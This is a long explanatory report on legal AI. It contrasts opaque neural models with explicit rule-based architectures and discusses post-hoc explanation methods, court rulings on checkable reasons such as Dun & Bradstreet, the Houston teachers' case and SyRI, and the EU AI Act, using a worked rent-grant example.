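# Auditable, explicit architectures for legal AI as an alternative to opaque models

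## What opaque and explicit legal systems are

Legal AI is software that does part of the work of applying law, such as working out whether someone qualifies for a benefit, estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, finding the relevant clause in a contract, or drafting a court filing. Such software comes in two broad designs. In an opaque model, a person cannot read and check how the input leads to the output, even with full access to the model. Most large neural networks are opaque, including language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to read and write natural language. In an explicit architecture, the rules, factors or weights that decide a case are written in readable form, and the system runs on them directly. A clear manual that accompanies a neural network does not make the network explicit, because the manual is not what the system runs.

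Explicit legal systems came before opaque ones. *Law and Logic* (Prakken and Sartor, 2015) credits an early translation of the British Nationality Act into a logic program with inspiring much of the later work on running legislation as code. Public agencies later used rule-based software to process benefit claims. Many recent designs are hybrids, in which a language model reads the text and explicit rules decide the case.

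### The four steps of a legal decision

Deciding a legal case takes four steps: finding the facts, choosing the rule, interpreting its terms, and drawing the conclusion. An invented statute on rent grants will serve as an example.

- Section 1. A tenant with a yearly income under 20,000 euros gets a rent grant.
- Section 2. A tenant who owns a home does not get the grant.
- Section 3. Section 2 does not apply if that home is unfit to live in.

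Ana, a tenant, earns 18,500 euros a year and owns a damp flat without heating. Somebody has to establish these facts from payslips, a land register and perhaps an inspection. Section 1 gives her the grant, section 2 takes it away, and section 3 may give it back. The hard step is interpretation, since the statute does not define "unfit to live in". An inspector can observe damp and a missing heater, but someone must decide whether they make the flat unfit in the legal sense. Once that is decided, the rules apply mechanically, and Ana gets the grant if the flat is unfit and not otherwise.

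Law schools teach a close relative of this scheme as IRAC, short for issue, rule, application, conclusion. *System L* (Li, Feng and Ng, 2026) proposes a legal reasoning system built around it. IRAC starts from a description of the facts and treats interpretation as part of application, which suits exam answers but hides the two places where Ana's case could most easily go wrong. Prakken and Sartor instead divide the work into determining the facts, classifying them under legal concepts, and deriving the consequences, and they say each part uses its own kind of reasoning. Fact-finding often involves probability. Classification relies on analogy, precedent, policy and the balancing of interests. Only deriving the consequences is mainly deductive, though exceptions and conflicts between rules complicate it.

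The steps do not always run in order. Li and colleagues imagine an employee accused of stealing a company laptop. If the laptop turns out to have held trade secrets, the issue becomes misuse of confidential information, and different rules apply. A system that separates the steps must therefore be able to return to earlier ones.

### How each design handles the steps

An opaque model merges them. Early systems for predicting judgments did this. Li and colleagues cite a classifier, built by Chalkidis and co-workers in 2019, that took in the text of a case and returned only an outcome label. Suppose an agency trained such a classifier on past rent grants and it refused Ana. It might have misread her income, ignored section 3, treated the flat as habitable, or followed a pattern in which homeowners usually lose. Ana would need a different remedy for each, such as a corrected record, an appeal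 on the law, or a new inspection, but she couldn't tell from the label which one to seek.

Current language models can write out all four steps under headings, but those steps are output and don't establish that the model has access to its own workings. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, argue that a model's reasoning path stays opaque even when a prompt asks it to reason step by step. Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, describe a carmaker that must show a court each legal step behind its self-driving car's decision after the car has harmed someone. If a deep neural network made the decision, they argue, the carmaker cannot do this without a long analysis after the event, and even that may be inconclusive.

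An explicit architecture gives each step its own component. Fact intake collects Ana's income and property, from a form or from documents that a language model reads, and stores every fact with its source. The rule base holds sections 1 to 3 in a language a machine can execute; translating legal text or facts into such a language is called formalisation. A solver is a program that derives what follows from given rules and facts, with the same result every time. Here it applies the rules until the outcome depends only on section 3. No rule settles whether "unfit to live in" applies to Ana's case. Lawyers call this kind of vagueness, about how a legal term applies to new facts, open texture. The system therefore abstains on that point and refers it to an official, who decides it and gives reasons. The solver then finishes the case. The trace, a record of the chain of rules and facts behind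 the result, includes the official's decision.

Designers place the language model at different points in this layout. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents the Aethis Eligibility Module, in which a language model reads legislation and writes the rules beforehand, and a solver alone decides individual cases. Each rule links to the clause it came from. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) also lets the model read documents while a case is running. A rule accepts the model's report only with evidence the rule can check, such as a quotation that appears word for word in the source. The design also records a failed model call, a garbled reply, an unclear judgement and a plain "unknown" as separate results. This matters for Ana because a missing inspection report ought to leave her claim open, but a carelessly written program could treat it as a finding that the flat is fit.

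Separation has drawbacks, and it does not guarantee a better answer. In some of the measurements Handschuh and colleagues report, a model alone does as well as the hybrid or better. Writing a rule down also does not make it right. If a programmer forgets section 3, an explicit system will refuse every owner of an uninhabitable ruin and produce a complete trace each time, though someone can at least find the error in the written rules.

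### Open code, interpretability, explanation and auditability

People often ask for "transparency" in legal software, which can mean at least four things. Each can exist completely or almost completely without the others.

Publishing source code lets outsiders read a program but not always verify its results. If a visa lottery's code is public, a reader can confirm that the program draws numbers at random, but not that it produced last year's winners, because a second run draws different numbers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to argue that open code is not enough for accountability. Kroll writes in an LSE blog article that the random draw may depend on factors such as the time of day, disk activity and mouse movements, which a later reviewer cannot restore. Published code reveals even less about a machine-learning system, because it shows how the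 model was trained, while the rule that decides cases is in the numbers that training produced. If those numbers were published too, outsiders could run the model but still could not read the rule.

A decision rule is interpretable if a person who has it can follow how it gets from input to output, even if the rule is kept secret from others. BOSCO, a Spanish government program, checks who may receive a subsidy on electricity bills. Regulations set the conditions, and a programmer can write conditions such as income, retirement and widowhood as plain if-then checks. Anyone with the code could presumably read it, but only the government had it. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) recounts how BOSCO automatically rejected a widowed pensioner whom the regulations entitled to the subsidy even above the income limit. After a compulsory re-registration, close to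 1.5 million people had the subsidy, compared with 2.4 million under the previous scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Some eligible people may never have applied, so the gap alone does not prove a fault in the program.

The Spanish non-profit Civio investigated the program and exposed significant errors in 2019 without having its code, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The regulations were public, so a rejection that contradicted them was visible from outside. Locating the faulty instruction, or ruling out others, requires the code. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to grant access to it in September 2025, but Civio still did not have it at the end of that year, according to its *Management Report 2025*.

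A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that the model or a separate method produces afterwards. If a neural network refuses Ana, for example, a second program might report that owning a home counted most against her. SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for this, estimate how much each input contributed to a result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a review of logical alternatives, describes such accounts as approximations that can be unstable. Ana now has a reason, but the network remains unreadable, its code may be secret, and she still cannot tell whether section 3 played any part. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and nothing in the reason Ana received shows that it is faithful.

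A system is auditable when its records let an outsider rerun a decision, trace it to its legal source and find where it went wrong. Heydari and Leowald also ask that the reviewer be able to see exactly where the system made a disputable judgement. None of this requires publishing the rules. A tax authority has good reason to hide how it selects returns for inspection, because evaders would adapt. It can still let a court's expert examine the rule under seal and rerun the disputed selection on the stored inputs. Readable rules do not make a system auditable if nobody kept the records, since an official may have bypassed the rule in the disputed case.

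An auditable legal system needs to be only partly interpretable. In the design by Handschuh and colleagues, the system stores each answer from the language model with its date, its prompt and the model's name, and can replay the whole run without calling the model again. An auditor who doubts that Ana's flat lacks heating can look up the sentence in the inspection report that supports this finding. The auditor can't see how the network found that sentence, but hardly needs to know for this purpose. The auditor does need to be able to read the rule that turns the facts into a legal result. If an opaque classifier made that decision, an agency could rerun it and get the same refusal each time without learning why Ana was refused.

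Cryptography can make the use of a secret rule partly checkable. An agency can commit to a rule in sealed digital form before it knows who will apply, and later publish a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Kroll and colleagues show that an agency can use such tools to assure the public that it applied one fixed rule to everybody. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the technique to AI systems whose owners want to protect a proprietary model. The technique guards against favouritism but does not amount to a full audit. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one. Nor could the Spanish pensioner have learned from a proof of consistency that BOSCO misapplied the regulations.

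### Kinds of legal task

How much an explicit design can offer depends on the task. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) divides legal AI into processing information, tasks that call for creativity, reasoning or judgment, and predicting the future. It finds that these uses differ greatly in how easy they are to evaluate, depending on whether a correct answer can be identified and whether the relevant information is observable. A slightly finer division helps when choosing an architecture: computing an entitlement, predicting a risk, reading a contract, arguing from precedent, and drafting. A single case file can involve several of these tasks.

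The case for explicit rules is strongest for computing entitlements, because the law states the conditions and there is one right result for most applicants. Heydari and Leowald group eligibility rules with deadlines, tax computations and cross-references between statutes, as matters that leave no room for competing readings. This slightly overstates how clear eligibility rules are, as section 3 of the rent statute shows, but the vague part is often small and easy to isolate. Prakken and Sartor report that, in practice, rule-based systems greatly reduced two main sources of error in benefit offices: officials' incomplete knowledge of the regulations and their difficulty in handling complicated conditions.

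Predicting a risk, such as the chance that a defendant will commit another crime, is different because no statute contains the answer. An explicit system for this task is usually a short table of points, whose weights come from data about earlier defendants. An auditor can check the arithmetic and see what each feature contributed, which makes the weights open to challenge. But no clause provides a legal basis for the number of points given for a prior arrest in the way that section 2 provides one for a refusal to Ana.

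Most of the difficulty with contracts lies in reading them. *NeuroSymbolic AI for Legal AI-TRISM* (Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on a clause under which one party covers the other against third-party claims, except those arising from the other's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Asked whether the duty extended to all third-party claims, both models answered yes and dropped the exception. The test dates from July 2025 and used GPT-4 and SaulLM, which are now old models, so it illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how often current models make it. A solver would not skip an exception that is in its rule base, but a person or model has to put it there first, and a misreading at that step carries through to the result.

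Arguing from precedent rarely yields one provable answer. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the parties to a contract after the concert hall it depended on had been destroyed. Li and colleagues ask whether the same principle helps a festival organiser whom a pandemic lockdown stops from using a rented venue. Both events were beyond the parties' control, but the lockdown closed the venue only temporarily, and a lawyer has to argue whether that difference matters. An explicit system does not settle the argument, but it can make it easier to inspect by naming such features as factors, each favouring one side, and showing which earlier cases support each way of weighing them.

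Explicit rules can decide the least in drafting, since reasonable lawyers disagree about how to write a given filing, but they can still handle the parts that have a right answer. Handschuh and colleagues describe one pattern in which the model only selects passages and writes the text around them, while rules insert the passages and any figures verbatim from the source. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes a similar division for legal research, which separates a curated store of legal texts and their successive versions from a reasoning agent. The agent, joined by human lawyers when the stakes are high, still weighs authorities, draws analogies and writes the opinion.

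## Why legal decisions need reasons that can be checked

An agency that already owns an accurate opaque model may ask why it should pay for readable rules and complete records. The usual answer is that an authority has duties to the people it decides about. They must be able to contest the decision, and an appeal body must be able to find the error in it. The authority must treat like cases alike, and its officials must show that they acted on lawful grounds. On this argument, a system that gives no checkable reasons fails these requirements and so should not decide cases. The requirements do not all support that conclusion equally well, because accurate results alone would satisfy part of them.

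### What each premise requires

Suppose the agency refuses the claim of Ana, the tenant with the damp flat. If it sends her the data it used, she can spot a wrong income figure without knowing the rule. To challenge a misreading of section 3, the exception for unfit homes, she also has to know that section 2 defeated her claim and that the system treated her flat as habitable. She therefore needs access to the inputs to contest the facts and readable reasoning to contest the law.

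Unlike Ana, an appeal body can decide the case afresh. A tribunal that collects the facts and applies the statute itself can reach the right result without looking at the software. But that corrects only one case. The same fault may affect other applicants who never appeal, and someone has to find the fault to help them. In a rule base, a reviewer can look for a missing exception such as section 3. With an opaque model, the reviewer has to run many test cases until a pattern appears, and even then doesn't learn what to change inside the model.

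Equal treatment depends mostly on results, so an auditor can test for it by submitting two files that differ only in the applicant's nationality and comparing the answers. This works on an opaque model as well as on a rule base. Kroll and colleagues' cryptographic proofs serve the same purpose when the rule is secret. Reasons become necessary when people disagree about which cases are alike. For example, whether a flat without heating is like a flat without a roof depends on why the law exempts unfit homes, so comparing outputs cannot settle the question.

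Accuracy does not show that a decision was made on lawful grounds. An official who refuses an applicant because of her religion acts unlawfully, even if her income was over the limit and the statute required a refusal anyway. Similarly, a model trained on past refusals could reach mostly correct results by using a feature that the law forbids it to use. To show that its ground was lawful, an agency has to know what the ground was, so it needs a faithful explanation. The demand for lawful grounds is strongest for public bodies, which may act only within their legal powers. A private phone company needs no statute to turn a customer away, though discrimination and data protection law limit how it may do so.

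### What courts have demanded

Courts in Luxembourg, Houston and The Hague have each decided how far the law guarantees reasons that can be checked. None of them required a fully readable model, and neither does the EU AI Act.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.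 The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. The Court derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest the decision, since a person can hardly challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The word "actually" matters because the firm's account did not fit the result. The Court required the firm to explain the procedure it had really used to profile CK, which amounts to requiring a faithful explanation, but did not require it to disclose the model itself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough to count as an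 explanation. The Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

A firm can produce such a statement for any model it can rerun, however opaque, by changing one input and watching the result. Sending customers the entire trace of an explicit system might fail the test, because few of them could follow it. But CK might learn from the statement that a different address would have got her the contract, without learning whether her address deserved any weight.

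Firms often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrecy, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm must then give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. An official can therefore check a faithful account even when the customer receives only a summary.

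The Houston case concerned whether people could check a calculation. The city's school district rated teachers partly on a score that compared their students' test-score growth with the state average for the grade or course. Software divided this score by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, and used the result to assign one of five ratings. SAS, the private company that ran the software, kept it secret from both the teachers and the district. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, so a teacher with a low score could lose their job.

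The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The district admitted that it never audited the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' own expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce them either. Even a proven mistake would not be corrected promptly, because the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's ratings. The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had been fired over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals.

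The court defined accuracy narrowly, as correct calculation by SAS's own method from the right data. A teacher with the software and the full data could have checked that by rerunning the program, even without understanding the statistics. The court rejected the teachers' claim that the score was a poor measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. It also let SAS keep its secrets and said the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. The opinion mentions *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court had allowed judges to consider a computerised risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the outcome.

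The Houston opinion came before trial and only allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported in October 2017 that the two sides had then settled. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge.

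The Dutch SyRI case suggests that a readable design is not enough if its details are kept secret. The government used SyRI to link personal data from several agencies and pick out people for fraud investigation. According to the State, each risk indicator added to a person's score, less probable indicators added more, and only a score that reached a fixed threshold could lead to a possible hit. The State called this a simple decision tree. It would not reveal the indicators or the model, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew these details, and it gave the judges no other way to verify its description.

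The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), held that the law behind the SyRI risk-profiling system violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that authorities may use risk profiles. But it found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how it was produced, when the State had no duty even to tell them it existed. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a danger that the system would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. Outsiders could not check whether the designers had dealt with that danger. The court also objected to the breadth of the data, which covered 17 categories, and to the lack of independent review before a project began.

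An explicit model that outsiders may not examine thus fared no better than an opaque one would have. The court said that further legal safeguards might compensate for the lack of insight into the model, but it did not specify which ones would be enough. The State never appealed, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. They include helping courts to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts, and helping authorities to assess claims to essential benefits. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the design, build in logging and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also design the system so that the court or agency using it can interpret its output and a person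 can oversee it. A provider can meet these duties with an opaque model if the model's output comes with enough information to use it properly.

Unlike most of these duties, Article 86 gives the person concerned a right they can invoke. People can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must rest on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A judge who had read a model's memo could probably comply by explaining how she used it and giving her own reasons, without anyone examining the model's workings. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation, reads the article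 more strictly, arguing that the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and that this includes disclosing the specific data used.

According to *Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants a right to an explanation. The GDPR already covers decisions that software makes alone, so the new right matters mainly where a person makes the decision with a system's help.

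In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and late national supervision as reasons. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by the new date only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a system in the autumn of 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the duties apply to it.

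The amendment did not postpone Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, while the delay applies to Chapter III. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the delayed chapter. It is therefore doubtful whether someone who loses a benefit today can rely on the right yet.

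Some explicit systems may fall outside the EU AI Act. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, which might describe Spain's BOSCO program with its if-then checks on electricity subsidies. However, a new annex in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the technologies that certifying bodies may assess, so readable rules may not be enough to exempt a system.

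### Hidden motives and tested accuracy

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor there, raised a difficulty for the demand for checkable reasons. Posner describes a "paradox of the official story", the gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they actually reach them. In one experiment he discussed, a defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic traits swayed judges at the margins when they decided a war crimes case. An opinion that cited only the governing rule would leave that influence out. If human judges may give reasons that differ from their motives, it seems unfair to reject a machine for doing the same.

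One reply is that a written reason is useful even when it is not the judge's motive. An appeal court can check whether the stated grounds support the outcome under the law without knowing what the judge was thinking. A judge who dislikes a defendant still has to find grounds that will pass this check, and sometimes there are none. But the same argument also supports using language models. They write polished opinions that are hard to tell from human ones, as the University of Chicago Law School reports, and an appeal court could test the grounds in those opinions in the same way.

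The parties can question a judge at the hearing, ask for another judge if they suspect bias, and appeal. The judge's name is on the ruling, and serious misconduct can end the judge's career. People can question a model too, but its answer is just another output, and Posner doubts that the reasons AI systems give drive their decisions. The law could allow appeals against a machine's ruling, but it could not discipline the machine, so a person or an agency would have to answer for the result. This seems to be why Posner wants a human "to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

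When a solver in an explicit architecture applies section 2 to Ana, the rule in the trace is the rule that produced the refusal. The stated reason for that step is therefore the real one, which few human institutions can guarantee. The two can differ again when the system abstains and an official decides whether the flat is unfit to live in. The official may write "the bathroom works" while thinking about the grant budget. Explicit design limits this problem to the steps that need judgment, which are often the ones people dispute.

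The other serious objection is that tested accuracy may protect people better than reasons do. Suppose that, out of 10,000 claims for rent grants, an opaque model gets 200 wrong and a rule base gets 600 wrong. Even if nobody overturns any of the model's errors, the rule base leaves fewer people wronged only if more than 400 of its 600 victims win an appeal, and many of them may lack the time or legal help to try. Human decision-makers may not be more accurate either. When Posner and colleagues had judges and AI models work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute, the models made no mistakes, while the judges disagreed with one another and sometimes erred.

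The calculation changes if all 600 errors come from a missing section 3, because one successful appeal then exposes the fault, and the agency can correct the rule and reopen the other 599 cases. The model's 200 errors may have no common cause that anyone can find. Accuracy can also be measured only where there are agreed right answers, which exist for an income limit but not for many disputes over what "unfit to live in" means. A low error rate is little help to a person whose case is among the 2 percent decided wrongly, because she cannot show that it is. In Houston, it was enough that the teachers had no way to find out whether their scores were wrong; they did not have to prove that many were.

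Accuracy still deserves more weight than defenders of reasons often give it. A right to contest decisions protects few people if few use it, and where the law gives a clear answer, it would be hard to defend an agency that chose a much less accurate system because it was readable. But the agency could not offer the error rate as its legal ground for refusing Ana.

### Whether trust shows that an explanation is good

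Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who lose a case, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

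| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The effects are large for a short text, but they brought people only to about the middle of the trust scales, and on average participants still leaned towards an appeal. The participants were also only imagining a loss, and someone who has really lost a home or a benefit might react differently.

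The increase in trust does not show that the explanations were good. Participants could not check what they read, and the experiment did not compare true explanations with false ones. A general explanation of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation, although a litigant cannot learn from a general explanation whether something went wrong in her own case. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, so a courteous but false explanation might build as much trust.

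Discouraging people from appealing is helpful when the ruling is correct but harmful when it is wrong. A more informative experiment would include both correct and incorrect rulings and measure whether explanations make people more likely to appeal the incorrect ones and less likely to appeal the correct ones.

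## Why explaining an opaque model afterwards may not be enough

An agency could keep its opaque model and add a second program that explains each decision afterwards, but such explanations rarely show whether a particular decision was right. The methods need fairly few resources, and many work on any model. If the explanations were good enough, the case for readable rules would be much weaker, because applicants would get their reasons and the agency would keep whatever accuracy the model offers.

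### How the main methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) introduced LIME, an explanation method that needs only the model's answers. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each weight estimates how strongly one input affects the output for cases similar to the original.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), compares the applicant's case with a reference group. It starts from the group's average score, puts in the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. These averages are the values' contributions, and they add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average.

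A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different result, such as "you would have received the grant if your income had been 500 euros lower". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as a way for people to understand, contest or alter automated decisions. A search program usually looks for the smallest such change. A related method finds anchors, which are rules such as "owns a home and earns over 15,000 euros". When an anchor's conditions are met, the model nearly always gives the same answer as in the case at hand.

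Many networks that process text calculate how much weight to give each word, and an attention map colours the words by those weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different patterns of attention could produce equivalent predictions, so the coloured words need not be the reason for the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation. The alternative patterns did poorly on their simple diagnostic test, so they argued that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless.

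Even a map that correctly marks the important words doesn't show how the network used them. If a map of the inspection report on Ana's damp flat highlights "no heating", the network may have counted the lack of heating as a sign that the flat is unfit to live in, or it may have learned that flats without heating usually fail to qualify.

### Correct explanations that disagree

Suppose the agency's model gives every claim a score and refuses all claims above 20. The agency doesn't know that the score always equals four points for each change of address in the past five years plus one point for each week of missing payslips. Ana has moved three times and lacks 12 weeks of payslips, so she scores 24 and her claim is refused. The average applicant has moved twice and lacks four weeks of payslips, and so scores 12. The average student has moved four times and lacks six weeks, and so scores 22.

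| Explanation of Ana's refusal | Address changes | Missing payslips |
|---|---|---|
| LIME weights | 4 per change | 1 per week |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | +4 | +8 |
| SHAP, compared with students | −4 | +6 |
| Counterfactual (either change is enough) | one fewer | four weeks fewer |

The SHAP values for all applicants come from simple arithmetic. Adding Ana's address changes first raises the average score from 12 to 16, and adding them last raises it from 20 to 24, so they contribute 4 points either way. Her payslips contribute the other 8.

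LIME ranks Ana's address changes above her payslips, while SHAP ranks the payslips first. If the agency compares her with students, her address changes seem to have helped her. All the figures are correct, because each method measures something different about the same formula. An agency that wanted the refusal to look reasonable could choose an explanation that stresses the payslips. If Ana had the formula, she could ask why address changes count at all, since the statute doesn't mention them.

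Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found similar disagreements on real data in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They applied four explanation methods to one model's result for one person, and the methods differed on which input mattered most. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell from those of a classifier trained on random labels. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent had encountered disagreements between explanations in their daily work.

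Developers looking for faults in their own model can try several explanation methods and learn from how the results differ. A refused applicant usually gets one explanation, and the agency that refused her chooses it. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. They conclude that post-hoc methods do not achieve the law's purposes there, because a complicated model generally has no single true explanation that a court could check the agency's explanation against.

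### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that always matched the model would be a readable version of it, so an agency could use the explanation and discard the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

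A second model built to explain an opaque one can match its predictions and still misstate the reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanatory model could reproduce most of the predictions by using race. A defendant would then be told that he is high risk because he is black, although the original model never used race. Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place, including the short risk scores she has helped to develop.

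The argument is strong against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against more modest ones. For example, "You would have received the grant with one fewer change of address" is too incomplete to replace the model that refused Ana, but it is exactly true of that model, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it.

A true but incomplete explanation may reveal very little about how a model decides other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out at least some of the ways the model might decide a sample of other cases. They prove that several common explanations rule out nothing when the model may be arbitrarily complex. These include SHAP values for decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals that are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible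 change. Such a model can decide Ana's file one way and almost identical files quite differently. The same explanations become informative if the recipient knows the model is simple, for example a tree of limited depth.

This supports Rudin to some extent, because it means explanations work best for models that hardly need them. Real models may be less erratic than the worst cases in the proofs, though. An agency's explanation would be more useful if it could also show that its model's output changes only slowly as the details in Ana's file change.

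Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that approximate explanations can still help people. Like Posner, they note that we accept people's stated reasons even though these may not be the real ones. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the relevant areas of the X-ray. The radiologists became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

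The result does not carry over easily to an applicant like Ana, who has been refused a grant. She lacks the advantages of a radiologist, who can look at the X-ray, has years of training, and wants the same outcome as the software's maker.

### Enough for a review, too little for a reversal

Whether an approximate explanation helps someone contest a result depends on what they have to prove. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence enough to trigger a review from evidence enough to overturn the decision. They show that the right counterfactual can be enough to trigger a review.

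In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. A program that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the missing year, although the dependence on race is what entitles him to complain. Checking for every forbidden influence is laborious because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman of colour who would have succeeded only if both her race and her sex had been different, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features.

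Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She could spot the mistake from a counterfactual only if it happened to mention a debt ratio she already meets, but she would see it immediately in a copy of the bank's records. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help them choose. The limit protects privacy, since with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive data.

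Explaining a decision may not be enough to overturn it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors cannot by themselves show that a given decision was wrong by the decision-maker's own standard, such as a bank's policy of lending whenever the true chance of repayment is above 80 percent. Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to a rejected applicant would have got the loan, and suppose the two really should be treated alike. Then the model must be wrong about one of them, but it may be the other person who should have been refused. LIME provides even weaker evidence, because a weight with an implausible sign shows at most that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, and that error may not affect any decision. Most models make errors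 somewhere, so such evidence would give a bank little reason to reverse its decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe evidence that could overturn a bank's loan decision. An applicant can prove that the bank's data about her were wrong and that the model gives a different result with the correct data. She can also present facts that the model did not use, much as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay. Or she can show that other models, which the bank had equally good reason to use, give differing results for her. If 30 out of 100 such models would have approved the loan and 70 would have refused it, the bank's way of building its model had at least a 30 percent chance of producing one that misjudged her, whichever decision is right.

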